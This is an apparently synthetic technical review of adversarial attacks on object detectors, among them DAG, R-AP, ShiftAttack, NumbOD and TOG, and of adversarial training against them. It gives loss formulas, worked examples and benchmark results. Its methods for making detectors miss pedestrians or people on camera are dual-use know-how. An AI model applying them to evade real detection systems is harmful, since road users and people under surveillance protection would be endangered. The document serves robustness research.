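# Attacks on the classification and box-regression losses of object detectors, and their use in adversarial training

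## Object detectors, their losses and adversarial training

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image, naming each one and drawing a rectangular box around it. Automated cars rely on detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and surveillance systems use them to find people. Modern detectors are neural networks and, like other neural networks, can be fooled by slight changes to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice. An attacker can use such changes to make a detector miss a car, give it the wrong name or report one on an empty road. Adversarial training defends against this by applying such attacks to the training images, keeping their correct labels and boxes, and training the detector on the attacked versions.

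Both the attack and the defence use a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. Training changes the network to lower the loss, while an attack changes the image to raise it. Detectors have separate losses for classifying objects and for placing boxes around them, and some have a third loss.

### From pixels to a list of objects

A detector starts with far more boxes than there are objects in the image. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple design. Its backbone, the shared network that extracts features, converts a 300 by 300 pixel image into several grids, some fine and some coarse. Each grid cell has four or six default boxes of preset shapes, 8,732 in all. For each default box, smaller parts of the network called heads compute a score for every class, including "background", and four offsets that move and resize the box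 to fit any object there. The adjusted boxes are the candidate boxes.

Some detectors also predict an objectness score for each candidate box, which estimates whether the box holds an object of any class. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) predicts four offsets, 80 class scores and one objectness score per box. SSD has no objectness score because its background class serves the same purpose.

Most candidates cover background, and several usually land on the same object, so the detector has to filter them. SSD first discards every candidate that scores below 0.01. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box still left. SSD reports at most 200 of the remaining boxes.

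Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Take a box of 100 by 100 pixels and a copy of it shifted sideways by 20. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, they share 6,000 and cover 14,000, and the IoU falls to 0.43. SSD sets its NMS limit at 0.45, so NMS removes the lower-scoring box in the first case and keeps both in the second. Zhang and Wang (2019) pointed out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* that NMS ties the two halves of the output together, because it uses class scores and box positions jointly.

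SSD and YOLOv3 are one-stage detectors, which compute classes and boxes in a single pass. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses two stages. The first scores about 20,000 default boxes, called anchors, for objectness alone, and NMS cuts these to roughly 2,000 proposals. The second takes the best 300 or so, assigns classes and refines the boxes. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that uses neither anchors nor NMS. It uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of its input to one another, to output a fixed number of predictions at once. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and the correct answer for all other predictions is "no object".

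All three designs have successors, but NMS remains common. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, still depend on it. Their own detector can run with either of two heads, one that gives 8,400 candidates per image and needs NMS, and one that gives at most 300 detections and does not. Neither head has an objectness score. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) present a transformer-based detector, the first real-time detector to pass 60 points of average precision on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes.

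### The losses

Computing a detector's loss first requires a rule for matching candidate boxes to objects. SSD matches each ground-truth object to the default box that overlaps it most, and to any other default box with an IoU above 0.5. The remaining default boxes count as background.

The classification loss is usually a cross-entropy. Write $p_i(c)$ for the probability that the detector gives to class $c$ in candidate $i$, and $c_i$ for the correct class:

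$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{i \in S} \log p_i(c_i)$$

A matched candidate that gives its correct class a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that gives it 0.1 adds 2.3. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) gives a generic form of the loss in which the set $S$ contains only the matched candidates. SSD also includes some background candidates, whose correct class is "background".

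For the box-regression loss, the common choice for a long time was smooth L1, from Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*. Let $M$ be the set of matched candidates, $t_{ij}$ the four predicted offsets of candidate $i$ and $t^*_{ij}$ the correct ones:

$$L_{box} = \sum_{i \in M}\ \sum_{j \in \{x,y,w,h\}} s(t_{ij} - t^*_{ij})$$

The function $s$ penalizes an error $z$ by $z^2/2$ when $|z| < 1$ and by $|z| - 1/2$ otherwise. The penalty therefore grows quadratically for small errors, as in ordinary regression, but only linearly for large ones. Girshick chose this because squared errors on boxes far from the target can produce very large gradients and derail training. The sum leaves out background candidates, such as a patch of empty road, because they have no correct box.

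The objectness loss, where a detector has one, is a binary cross-entropy. Here $o_i$ is the predicted objectness, $o^*_i$ is 1 for a candidate that should hold an object and 0 for one that should not, and the sum in its generic form runs over all $N$ candidates:

$$L_{obj} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, o^*_i \log o_i + (1-o^*_i)\log(1-o_i) \,\right]$$

Real detectors depart from these generic forms, mostly in how they treat background.

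| Detector | Classification loss | Box-regression loss | Objectness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, Liu and colleagues | Matched boxes, plus the worst-scored background boxes, at most three per match | Matched boxes | None |
| Faster R-CNN, first stage, Ren and colleagues | None | Anchors that overlap an object well | A random sample of 256 anchors, at most half of them on objects |
| YOLOv3, Redmon and Farhadi | The one best box for each object | The same boxes | All boxes except near misses, which overlap an object by more than 0.5 without being its best box |
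| DETR, Carion and colleagues | All predictions, with "no object" cases at a tenth of the weight | Matched predictions | None |

In every design, the box-regression loss covers only the candidates on real objects. The thousands of background candidates contribute to the loss through objectness or a background class.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of these losses. The weights are largely a matter of convenience. When Ren and colleagues varied the weight on box regression from 0.1 to 100, accuracy on VOC 2007 stayed between 67.2% and 69.9%. An attacker who raises the same sum inherits those weights, along with any difference in scale between the terms. SSD divides a horizontal error by the default box's width, so a 40-pixel error on a default box 100 pixels wide adds only 0.08 to the loss, while a confident wrong label adds 2 or more.

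### Scoring a detector

Benchmarks measure a detector's average precision rather than its losses. They count a detection as correct if it has the right class, its IoU with a real object reaches a set threshold, and no higher-scoring detection has already been matched to that object. An evaluator goes through the detections from the highest score to the lowest, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision summarizes the precision across all levels of recall, and its mean over the classes is the detector's overall score. AP50 is this score at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and AP75 is the score at 0.75.

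Whether the shifted boxes from earlier count as correct depends on the IoU threshold. A box shifted by 20 pixels has an IoU of 0.67, so it is correct under AP50 but wrong under AP75. A box shifted by 40 pixels has an IoU of 0.43 and fails both. An attack that shifted every box by 20 pixels would therefore leave AP50 unchanged.

YOLOv3 shows a gap of this kind even without an attack. It trailed the best version of RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, by 3.2 points on AP50 and 9.7 on AP75, because its boxes were in roughly the right place but poorly aligned. Redmon and Farhadi doubted that this mattered much, citing a finding that people struggle to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. They argued that a wrong label is far more obvious than a slightly shifted box. Their point about usefulness is fair, but the gap also means that AP50 alone is a poor test of an attack on box regression.

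Papers define mean average precision (mAP) differently. Zhang and Wang use it for the score at a threshold of 0.5. On COCO it usually means the average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, also define it as an average across thresholds. YOLOv3 scores 57.9 at 0.5 and 33.0 when averaged from 0.5 to 0.95.

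### How an attacker raises a loss

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$. Researchers usually keep it small by requiring that no pixel value change by more than a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. For instance, Zhang and Wang use a budget of 8 for pixel values from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

The basic attacks assume white-box access: the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient of a loss with respect to every pixel. (With black-box access the attacker can only submit images and look at the output, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it carries over.) The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed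 moving every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct answer. Such a small change can have a large effect because images have many pixels. A 300 by 300 colour image has 270,000 values, and tiny changes to them add up if they all push the output in the same direction. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

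FGSM trusts a gradient measured at one point, and the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and measures the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at different perturbed images with nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and therefore that a network able to withstand PGD should withstand the others.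 They tested classifiers of small images, each with a single loss.

### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\ \right]$$

The inner problem is the attack, which looks for the worst perturbation the budget allows. The outer problem is ordinary training on the resulting images. The formula is attractive because, if it could be solved exactly, a low loss at the worst perturbation would guarantee a low loss at every allowed perturbation. In practice, FGSM or PGD only approximates the inner maximum.

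The approximation can still make a network much more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, and its error rate on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size instead, the error rate was still 86.2%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and its accuracy was 46% under the strongest white-box attacks they tried.

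The inner problem depends on $\theta$, which changes with every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore kept making new attacks against the current version of the model, and Zhang and Wang do the same for detectors with each batch of images. These regenerated attacks take much more computation, since ten steps of PGD add ten forward and backward passes through the network for every one that training already needs. Fixed attacks take less because an engineer makes the attacked images once and stores them, as Winter and colleagues do when they train on a prepared dataset. But a stored image that was the worst case for an earlier network may be easy for the one in training.

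The same distinction applies to testing. The CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy under white-box attack but 64% when the attacks came from other models. A detector tested only on stored adversarial images can therefore seem more robust than it is.

For an image classifier the $L$ in the formula needs no discussion. There is one loss, the attack raises it and training lowers it. With a detector the two uses of $L$ can come apart, because researchers have built attacks on each of the losses as well as on their sum. Training still has to lower the whole loss $L_{det}$, or the detector would stop naming objects or stop placing boxes. The attack can aim at any loss $L_{att}$:

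$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, L_{det}(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\, \right], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{att}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Setting $L_{att}$ equal to $L_{det}$ restores the original problem and, in theory, its guarantee. But the attack must then maximize a sum whose terms differ in scale and can push the same pixel in opposite directions. Choosing any other loss gives up the guarantee in the hope of better training images. It is an open question how much a detector's eventual robustness depends on which loss the inner problem maximizes.

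## How attacks on the classification and box-regression losses work

The attacks that researchers now use in adversarial training developed from attacks meant only to break detectors. Early attacks targeted only class scores, because researchers already knew how to fool image classifiers and part of a detector is in effect a classifier that runs on many boxes. Later attacks moved the boxes, disrupted the proposals of two-stage detectors, or did several of these at once.

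### Dense adversary generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced dense adversary generation (DAG). An attack on an image classifier has to change only one prediction, but Faster R-CNN classifies each of its proposals separately and can still report a dog if a single proposal on the dog keeps the right label. DAG therefore searches for one perturbation that makes the detector misclassify every proposal on every object.

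The attack first assigns each proposal a wrong label. For each image it draws a random reshuffling of the classes in which no class keeps its place, so all the dog proposals in an image might become "sheep". Write $f_c(x,n)$ for the score of class $c$ on proposal $n$, before the network converts scores into probabilities. With $l_n$ as the correct class and $l'_n$ as the assigned wrong one, the loss is

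$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[\, f_{l_n}(x,n) - f_{l'_n}(x,n) \,\right]$$

FGSM and PGD raise the detector's training loss. DAG has a loss of its own and lowers it, which brings the correct class's score down and the wrong one's up. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the current image and collect the active set $T_m$, the proposals whose highest score still belongs to the correct class.
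2. For these proposals only, compute how each pixel value affects the wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, and add up the results: $r_m = \sum_{n \in T_m} \nabla_x \left[ f_{l'_n}(x,n) - f_{l_n}(x,n) \right]$.
3. Rescale the sum to $r'_m = \gamma\, r_m / \|r_m\|_\infty$, with $\gamma = 0.5$.
4. Add $r'_m$ to the image and start again.

The rescaling sets the largest pixel change in each step to half a level on the scale from 0 to 255. The other pixel values change in proportion to their gradients, whereas FGSM and PGD move every value by the same amount. DAG stops when the active set is empty or after 150 iterations. It has no fixed perturbation budget, so a pixel value could move by up to 75 levels. The attack on a Faster R-CNN with a 16-layer VGG backbone took 41 iterations on average.

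In one iteration of an invented example, an image contains a dog and a car, and the reshuffling turns "dog" into "sheep" and "car" into "boat".

| Proposal | Correct class | Assigned wrong class | Best of the other classes | In the active set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog 6.0 | sheep 2.0 | cat 3.1 | Yes |
| B | dog 3.0 | sheep 2.5 | cat 1.2 | Yes |
| C | car 2.0 | boat 1.0 | bus 2.4 | No |

The loss is 4.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 5.5, but only proposals A and B enter the gradient, because the detector already classifies C as a bus. Suppose that raising one pixel value by one level would increase the sheep-minus-dog difference by 0.03 for A and 0.01 for B, and that no other pixel value has a larger total than this 0.04. The scaling factor is then 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5, and this pixel value rises by 0.5. For another pixel value, the changes are −0.03 for A and +0.01 for B. The total is −0.02, so that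 value falls by 0.25, which helps the attack on A and slightly hurts the attack on B.

Each change has a tiny effect, but an image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Suppose the changes together move A's scores to 5.2 for dog and 2.6 for sheep, and B's to 2.6 for dog and 2.8 for sheep. B is now classified as a sheep and drops out of the active set. The next iteration works on A alone, unless the new image also causes C to be classified as a car again, in which case C joins the active set. C's case also shows that the assigned label only gives the attack a direction, because DAG stops attacking a proposal as soon as any wrong class scores highest.

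Changing the image also changes the proposals, which nearly defeats the attack. A perturbation that fools the detector on all 300 original proposals can fail on a new one a few pixels away. Xie and colleagues raised the NMS threshold in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the attack, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. For boxes 100 pixels wide, a threshold of 0.70 removes lower-scoring neighbours within about 18 pixels to either side, while 0.90 removes only those within about 5. Almost any box that the detector might propose later is then close to one on which DAG has already fooled it. The detector's accuracy fell further as the proposals became denser.

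DAG keeps only the proposals from this dense set that overlap an object with an IoU above 0.1 and have a score above 0.1 for that object's class. It ignores background proposals, so it is not optimized to produce detections where there are no objects.

On the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007, DAG cut the mAP of the VGG-based Faster R-CNN from 69.14 to 5.92. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image, the mAP was 68.68. Shuffling keeps the same pixel changes but moves them, so the damage comes from their pattern, not their size. Training the same detector on a larger set of ordinary images gave no protection, and its mAP fell from 72.07 to 3.36. The pattern was specific to the network, however. Perturbations made for the VGG version lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone only from 58.70 to 56.41.

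Those detectors are now outdated, but researchers still use DAG as a test. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) ran it for 100 iterations on an undefended SSD, reducing its AP50 from 78.7 to 0.0.

DAG's loss does not include the box coordinates, so a detector under attack may draw an accurate box around a dog but label it a sheep. This mistake lowers average precision in two ways, because it counts as both a missed dog and a false sheep. An average precision near zero therefore does not show that the boxes have moved.

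### Raising one loss with PGD

Zhang and Wang showed that many attacks on detectors use variants of the detector's training losses, either individually or combined. The simplest attacks use PGD to increase one loss, either the classification loss $L_{cls}$ or the box-regression loss $L_{box}$. For training, Zhang and Wang use a one-step version that takes less computation. They start from a random point within the budget $\varepsilon$, take a step of length $\varepsilon$ and clip the result to the budget. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, use 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$ for testing, because that step size did the most damage of the four they tried. At a budget of 8, each step changes a pixel value by 2 levels, so a value can reach the edge of the budget in four steps and the other 16 can adjust the perturbation.

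The classification-loss attack needs no wrong label, since anything that lowers the probability of the correct class raises the loss. It also weights candidates differently from DAG. The derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to the correct class's score is $-(1-p)$, so a candidate that gives its correct class a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1 in the gradient, and one at 0.1 has a weight of 0.9. PGD therefore pushes hardest on candidates it has already fooled, while DAG drops them. In theory this is a weakness, since the confident candidates are the ones the attack still has to fool. SSD's classification loss also includes some background candidates, so this attack can push the prediction for empty road towards an object class, which DAG does not do.

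When the box-loss attack uses smooth L1, a perfectly placed box has no error and therefore no gradient. The attack enlarges existing errors rather than moving boxes toward a chosen position, so it pushes a box that is slightly too far left further left. Starting from a random perturbation helps because it creates small errors for the attack to enlarge.

One might expect AP50 to survive this fairly well. A box 100 pixels wide has to slide sideways by more than 33 pixels before its IoU with the object falls below 0.5. In fact AP50 collapses. Li, Chen and Hu attacked undefended detectors on VOC 2007 with a budget of 8:

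| Detector | No attack | Classification-loss attack | Box-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The damage in the last column may not come entirely from moved boxes, because an attack on one loss also harms the other task through the backbone that both tasks share.

Lébé and colleagues found much the same with 40 steps and a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. This limits the total change but not how it is distributed across the image. Their SSD's score fell from 78.7 to 1.8 under the classification-loss attack and to 2.6 under the box-loss attack. The limit was 3.0 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 1.5 levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly over a 300 by 300 colour image.

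On two other datasets they used larger images and a budget of 1.0, which is about a seventh of a level when spread evenly. For KITTI, a set of driving scenes, AP50 dropped from 79.8 to 22.9 under the classification-loss attack and to 27.5 under the box-loss attack. For LARD, a set of simulated runway approaches, it dropped from 95.1 to 2.6 and 1.6, respectively. The box-loss attack was slightly stronger on LARD, but the order hardly matters when scores are this close to zero. Undefended detectors are too weak to be used to rank the attacks, so any real difference between the attacks has to show up on detectors that resist them.

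### Attacking the proposal stage

DAG uses Faster R-CNN's proposals but attacks the class scores that the second stage gives them. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) attacks the proposals themselves. If the first stage supplies no usable proposals, the second has nothing to classify. Many detectors also shared the same few designs for the first stage, so an attack on it might work on detectors the attacker had never seen.

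Their attack, R-AP, selects the proposals that overlap an object with an IoU above 0.1 and have an objectness score $s_j$ above 0.4. For the selected proposals, $z_j = 1$, and for all others $z_j = 0$. The attack then lowers the sum of two losses:

$$L_{label} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j$$

$$L_{shape} = \sum_j z_j \left[ (\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2 \right]$$

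Lowering the label loss reduces the detector's confidence that a proposal contains an object. The shape loss pulls the four predicted offsets towards $\tau = 10^5$. Ordinary offsets are around 1 or less, so it exerts the same pull on every selected box, to the right, downwards and towards a larger size. The box-loss PGD attack instead pushes each box further in the direction of its existing error.

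R-AP rescales each gradient to a fixed length of 30 and subtracts it from the image. It stops after 210 iterations, when no selected proposals remain, or when the image's peak signal-to-noise ratio drops below 30 decibels. That limit corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels out of 255, though individual pixels can change by much more.

With this choice of $\tau$, the derivative of the shape loss with respect to an offset is about −200,000. The derivative of the label loss with respect to the network's raw score, before its conversion into a probability, is $1 - s_j$, which is below 0.6 for every selected proposal. R-AP adds the two losses without weights and rescales only their total. The shape loss therefore determines almost the whole direction of each step, unless the pixels influence the scores some 300,000 times as strongly as they influence the offsets. Taken literally,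 the formula describes nearly a pure box attack. Li, Tian and colleagues report results only for the sum, so their experiments do not measure how much the label loss adds.

On 3,000 images from COCO, R-AP lowered the score of a VGG-based Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 47.3 to 3.1 at 0.7. Random noise lowered the score at 0.5 only to 58.7. The largest network tested, a Faster R-CNN with a 152-layer backbone, fell from 64.8 to 17.3 under R-AP.

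R-AP was meant to work on unseen detectors, but it did so only partly. Li, Tian and colleagues summed perturbations made for five proposal networks and applied the result to R-FCN, a two-stage detector that was not used to make them. R-FCN's score fell from 60.1 to 47.0. One-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO have no proposal stage for R-AP to attack.

DAG and R-AP are also slow. Nguyen and colleagues cite measurements ranging from one minute to more than ten minutes per image. Even at one minute per image, regenerating the attacks during one training pass over the 16,551 images of the usual VOC set would take more than eleven days. This is a practical reason training methods use FGSM or a few steps of PGD on the detector's own losses.

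### Promoting badly placed boxes through NMS

An attacker can also get badly placed boxes into the output without moving any boxes. When two candidates overlap, NMS keeps the one with the higher score, even if the other fits the object better. ShiftAttack exploits this by making poorly placed boxes outscore better ones, so that NMS discards the better ones.

Suppose one candidate box fits a car of 100 by 100 pixels exactly and scores 0.9, while another of the same size sits 35 pixels to the side and scores 0.6. Their IoU is 6,500 / 13,500 = 0.48, which is above SSD's NMS limit of 0.45, so NMS normally deletes the misplaced box because it scores lower. If an attack raises the misplaced box's score to 0.95, NMS deletes the accurate box instead. The remaining box has an IoU of only 0.48 with the car, so it counts as wrong even under AP50, which requires 0.5.

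In this example, only a narrow range of shifts, from about 33 to 38 pixels, both removes the good box and fails the AP50 threshold. With smaller shifts, the swap can lower AP75 but not AP50. The example also shows that the two tasks are not fully separate, because a change in the scores produces an error in position.

Other attacks make NMS delete too few boxes. Nguyen and colleagues describe Daedalus, which shrinks the candidate boxes until they barely overlap, so NMS keeps many false detections. Detectors that work without NMS, such as DETR, are not vulnerable to either kind of attack.

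### Attacking both branches at once

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) argues that a detector can still find a person if the patch meant to hide them attacks only one loss. If the patch lowers only the class scores, post-processing can rebuild a detection from the boxes, which remain accurate. If it only displaces the boxes, the confidence score for the person stays high. The paper's patch therefore attacks classification, box regression and post-processing together.

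This claim is too strong in general, because attacking either loss alone reduced the accuracy of the undefended detectors described above to nearly zero. It is more plausible for a patch, which covers only part of the scene and has to keep working as the light and viewpoint change, so causing one kind of error may not be enough.

When the losses are added together, their gradients can conflict. In *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) therefore gave all their losses the same goal. Their attack, LGP, changes the shape, position and class of each candidate so that it resembles background. They also criticized DAG and R-AP for choosing targets in a way that lets objects with many proposals dominate the gradient while objects with few contribute little. LGP picks a fixed number of good candidates for each object and tracks them across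 iterations by finding the closest matches in the new output. This tracking handles the shifting of proposals between iterations, which also led Xie and colleagues to use 3,000 proposals.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NumbOD*, take a similar approach with a simpler loss for the boxes. For each object they select the candidates that overlap it best, and for the classification part they use only candidates that still have the correct label. The attack then lowers two losses over the $N$ selected candidates:

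$$J_{loc} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} s(B_n - B^t_n), \qquad J_{cls} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} \left[\, \log p_n(\text{correct}) - \log p_n(\text{background}) \,\right]$$

Here $B_n$ holds the coordinates of a predicted box's top-left and bottom-right corners, $B^t_n$ holds their targets, and $s$ is smooth L1 applied to each coordinate. Both corners have the same target, the point (0, 0) at the edge of the image, so the box moves away from the object and shrinks towards a single point. Meanwhile, $J_{cls}$ pushes the detector to classify the object as background. Zhou and colleagues give $J_{cls}$ a weight of 100. They add a third loss that favours changes to fine texture over changes to coarse shapes, because they expect texture changes to affect the network more and be less noticeable to people.

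NumbOD needs only the detector's final boxes and scores, so it also works on designs without proposals or NMS. On COCO images with a budget of 8, it lowered the AP50 of Faster R-CNN from 50.98 to 0.38 and that of Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 60.79 to 1.69. VFNet, a one-stage detector, was the most robust of the nine detectors attacked, but its AP50 still fell from 51.31 to 5.49.

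Zhou and colleagues also ran older attacks on the same Faster R-CNN. FGSM reduced AP50 to 17.81, R-AP to 11.30, PGD to 3.96, DAG to 3.36 and LGP to 1.49. The comparison is not quite even, because R-AP and LGP do not limit each pixel value and ran with their original settings. Removing any of NumbOD's losses made it weaker, which is some evidence that the box loss strengthens the attack. But NumbOD's AP50 of 0.38 is only three points lower than that of DAG, which ignores boxes, and the detector is useless at either score.

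The better argument for attacking both branches is that average precision does not separate wrong labels from misplaced boxes. In Zhou and colleagues' example images, LGP left boxes on the main objects despite its very low score, whereas NumbOD displaced or removed them. A system that brakes for anything in its path might still react to a correctly placed box with the wrong label. However, a handful of images cannot establish how often the two attacks differ in this way.

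The table below lists the attacks by the loss they use. A targeted attack is meant to cause a result the attacker chose, and an untargeted attack is meant to cause any error. Papers sometimes label the same attack differently. Nguyen and colleagues classify R-AP as untargeted, while Zhang and Wang count its box part as targeted because it pulls the offsets towards set values.

| Attack | Loss used | Part of the detector | Targeted or untargeted |
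|---|---|---|---|
| DAG, Xie and colleagues | Correct-class score minus wrong-class score | Class scores of the second stage | Targeted, but stops at any wrong class |
| Classification-loss PGD, Zhang and Wang | The detector's classification loss | Classification head and backbone | Untargeted |
| Box-loss PGD, Zhang and Wang | The detector's box-regression loss | Box head and backbone | Untargeted |
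| R-AP, Li, Tian and colleagues | Log of the objectness score, plus distance of the offsets from $10^5$ | Proposal stage | Untargeted for scores, targeted for boxes |
| ShiftAttack | Favours poorly placed boxes over good ones | Ranking of candidates in NMS | Aims at misplaced boxes |
| LGP, Li, Xu and colleagues | Shape, position and class losses | Candidates before NMS | Targeted at background |
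| NumbOD, Zhou and colleagues | Distance of the box from (0, 0), correct-class against background probability, and texture | Final boxes and scores | Targeted at background and the image corner |

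## Attacks that make objects vanish, appear or change label

PGD attacks on a single loss cause a detector to make errors but don't control what kind. Many attackers need a specific kind. Someone who wants to walk past a security camera needs the detector to miss a person, and gains nothing if it still reports the person along with objects that aren't there. Targeted adversarial objectness gradient (TOG; Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose the kind of error, with versions that make objects vanish, fabricate objects or change objects' labels.

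### Training in reverse

Like training, TOG lowers a loss, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the image until the output matches a false answer $y^*$, which the attacker writes in the same format as a training label:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y^*)\right)\right)$$

TOG's update has a minus sign where PGD's has a plus because TOG lowers the loss on a false answer, while PGD raises the loss on the correct one. The attack starts from the clean image and stops when it succeeds or reaches the step limit.

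Chow and colleagues derive the attacks from the loss of YOLOv3. Let $m_i = 1$ if the answer places an object in candidate box $i$, and $m_i = 0$ if it does not. With $o_i$ as the predicted objectness, $e_i$ as the squared error of the box and $k_i$ as the cross-entropy of its class label, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log o_i \;-\; \lambda_{no}\sum_i (1-m_i)\log(1-o_i) \;+\; \lambda_{box}\sum_i m_i e_i \;+\; \sum_i m_i k_i$$

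For the vanishing attack, the false answer is an empty list. Every $m_i$ is then 0, and three of the four terms disappear:

$$L(x, \varnothing) = -\lambda_{no}\sum_{i} \log(1-o_i)$$

Lowering this sum pushes every objectness score towards 0. The attack works without class labels or box positions because YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by the class probability and drops any box whose product is too low.

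The loss $-\log(1-o_i)$ also gives the most weight to objects that the detector still finds. Its derivative with respect to the network's raw objectness score is $o_i$, so a candidate with an objectness of 0.95 has a weight of 0.95 and one at 0.01 has a weight of 0.01. Classification-loss PGD instead gives most of the weight to candidates it has already fooled.

For fabrication, Chow and colleagues treat the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer and raise the loss instead of lowering it. All four terms now contribute. Suppose the detector finds three objects, each with an objectness of 0.95, among its 10,647 candidates. Raising the second term increases the objectness of the 10,644 background candidates. Raising the first lowers the objectness of the three real detections, and raising the last two makes their boxes and labels less accurate. The attack therefore removes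 real objects as well as adding false ones.

False boxes dominate because there are so many background candidates. If each has an objectness of 0.001, their gradient weights add up to 10.6, before multiplying by $\lambda_{no}$. A real detection at 0.95 has a weight of 0.05 in the first term, or 0.15 for all three. The box term contributes nothing at the first step, since the detector's boxes match themselves exactly.

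To mislabel objects, TOG builds a false answer by changing the class labels in the detector's own output, then lowers the loss against it. The boxes and objectness scores already nearly match this answer. If a step disturbs them, the loss rises and later steps tend to correct them, so the attack changes the labels and leaves the boxes in place. The attacker can change only one class, for instance by having stop signs labeled as umbrellas while the detector still finds the people and cars around them.

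Chow and colleagues choose the wrong labels in two ways. The most-likely target is the class with the second-highest probability, and the least-likely target is the class with the lowest. In one image of a person riding a bicycle, the attack with most-likely targets made the detector label the person a dog and the bicycle a horse. With least-likely targets, the detector labelled both as buses, each with at least 95% confidence.

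### A second version of the same attack

Later in the same year, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defined vanishing and fabrication attacks using only the objectness loss, computed against a target that contains no objects. The vanishing attack lowers this loss, and the fabrication attack raises it.

This doesn't change the vanishing attack on YOLOv3, because an empty answer already leaves only the "no object" term, and the constant $\lambda_{no}$ doesn't affect the sign of the gradient. But the fabrication attack now raises the objectness of every candidate, including those on real objects, and no longer tries to spoil their boxes or labels. The older fabrication formula appears almost unchanged in the companion paper as an untargeted attack on the whole loss, with the correct answer in place of the detector's own output.

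Both papers use a budget of 0.031 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about 8 out of 255, and ten steps. The *TOG* experiments use a step size of 0.008, or about 2 out of 255. The mAP scores below are for VOC:

| Detector and paper | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabeling, most likely | Mislabeling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, *TOG* | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
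| YOLOv3, companion paper | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
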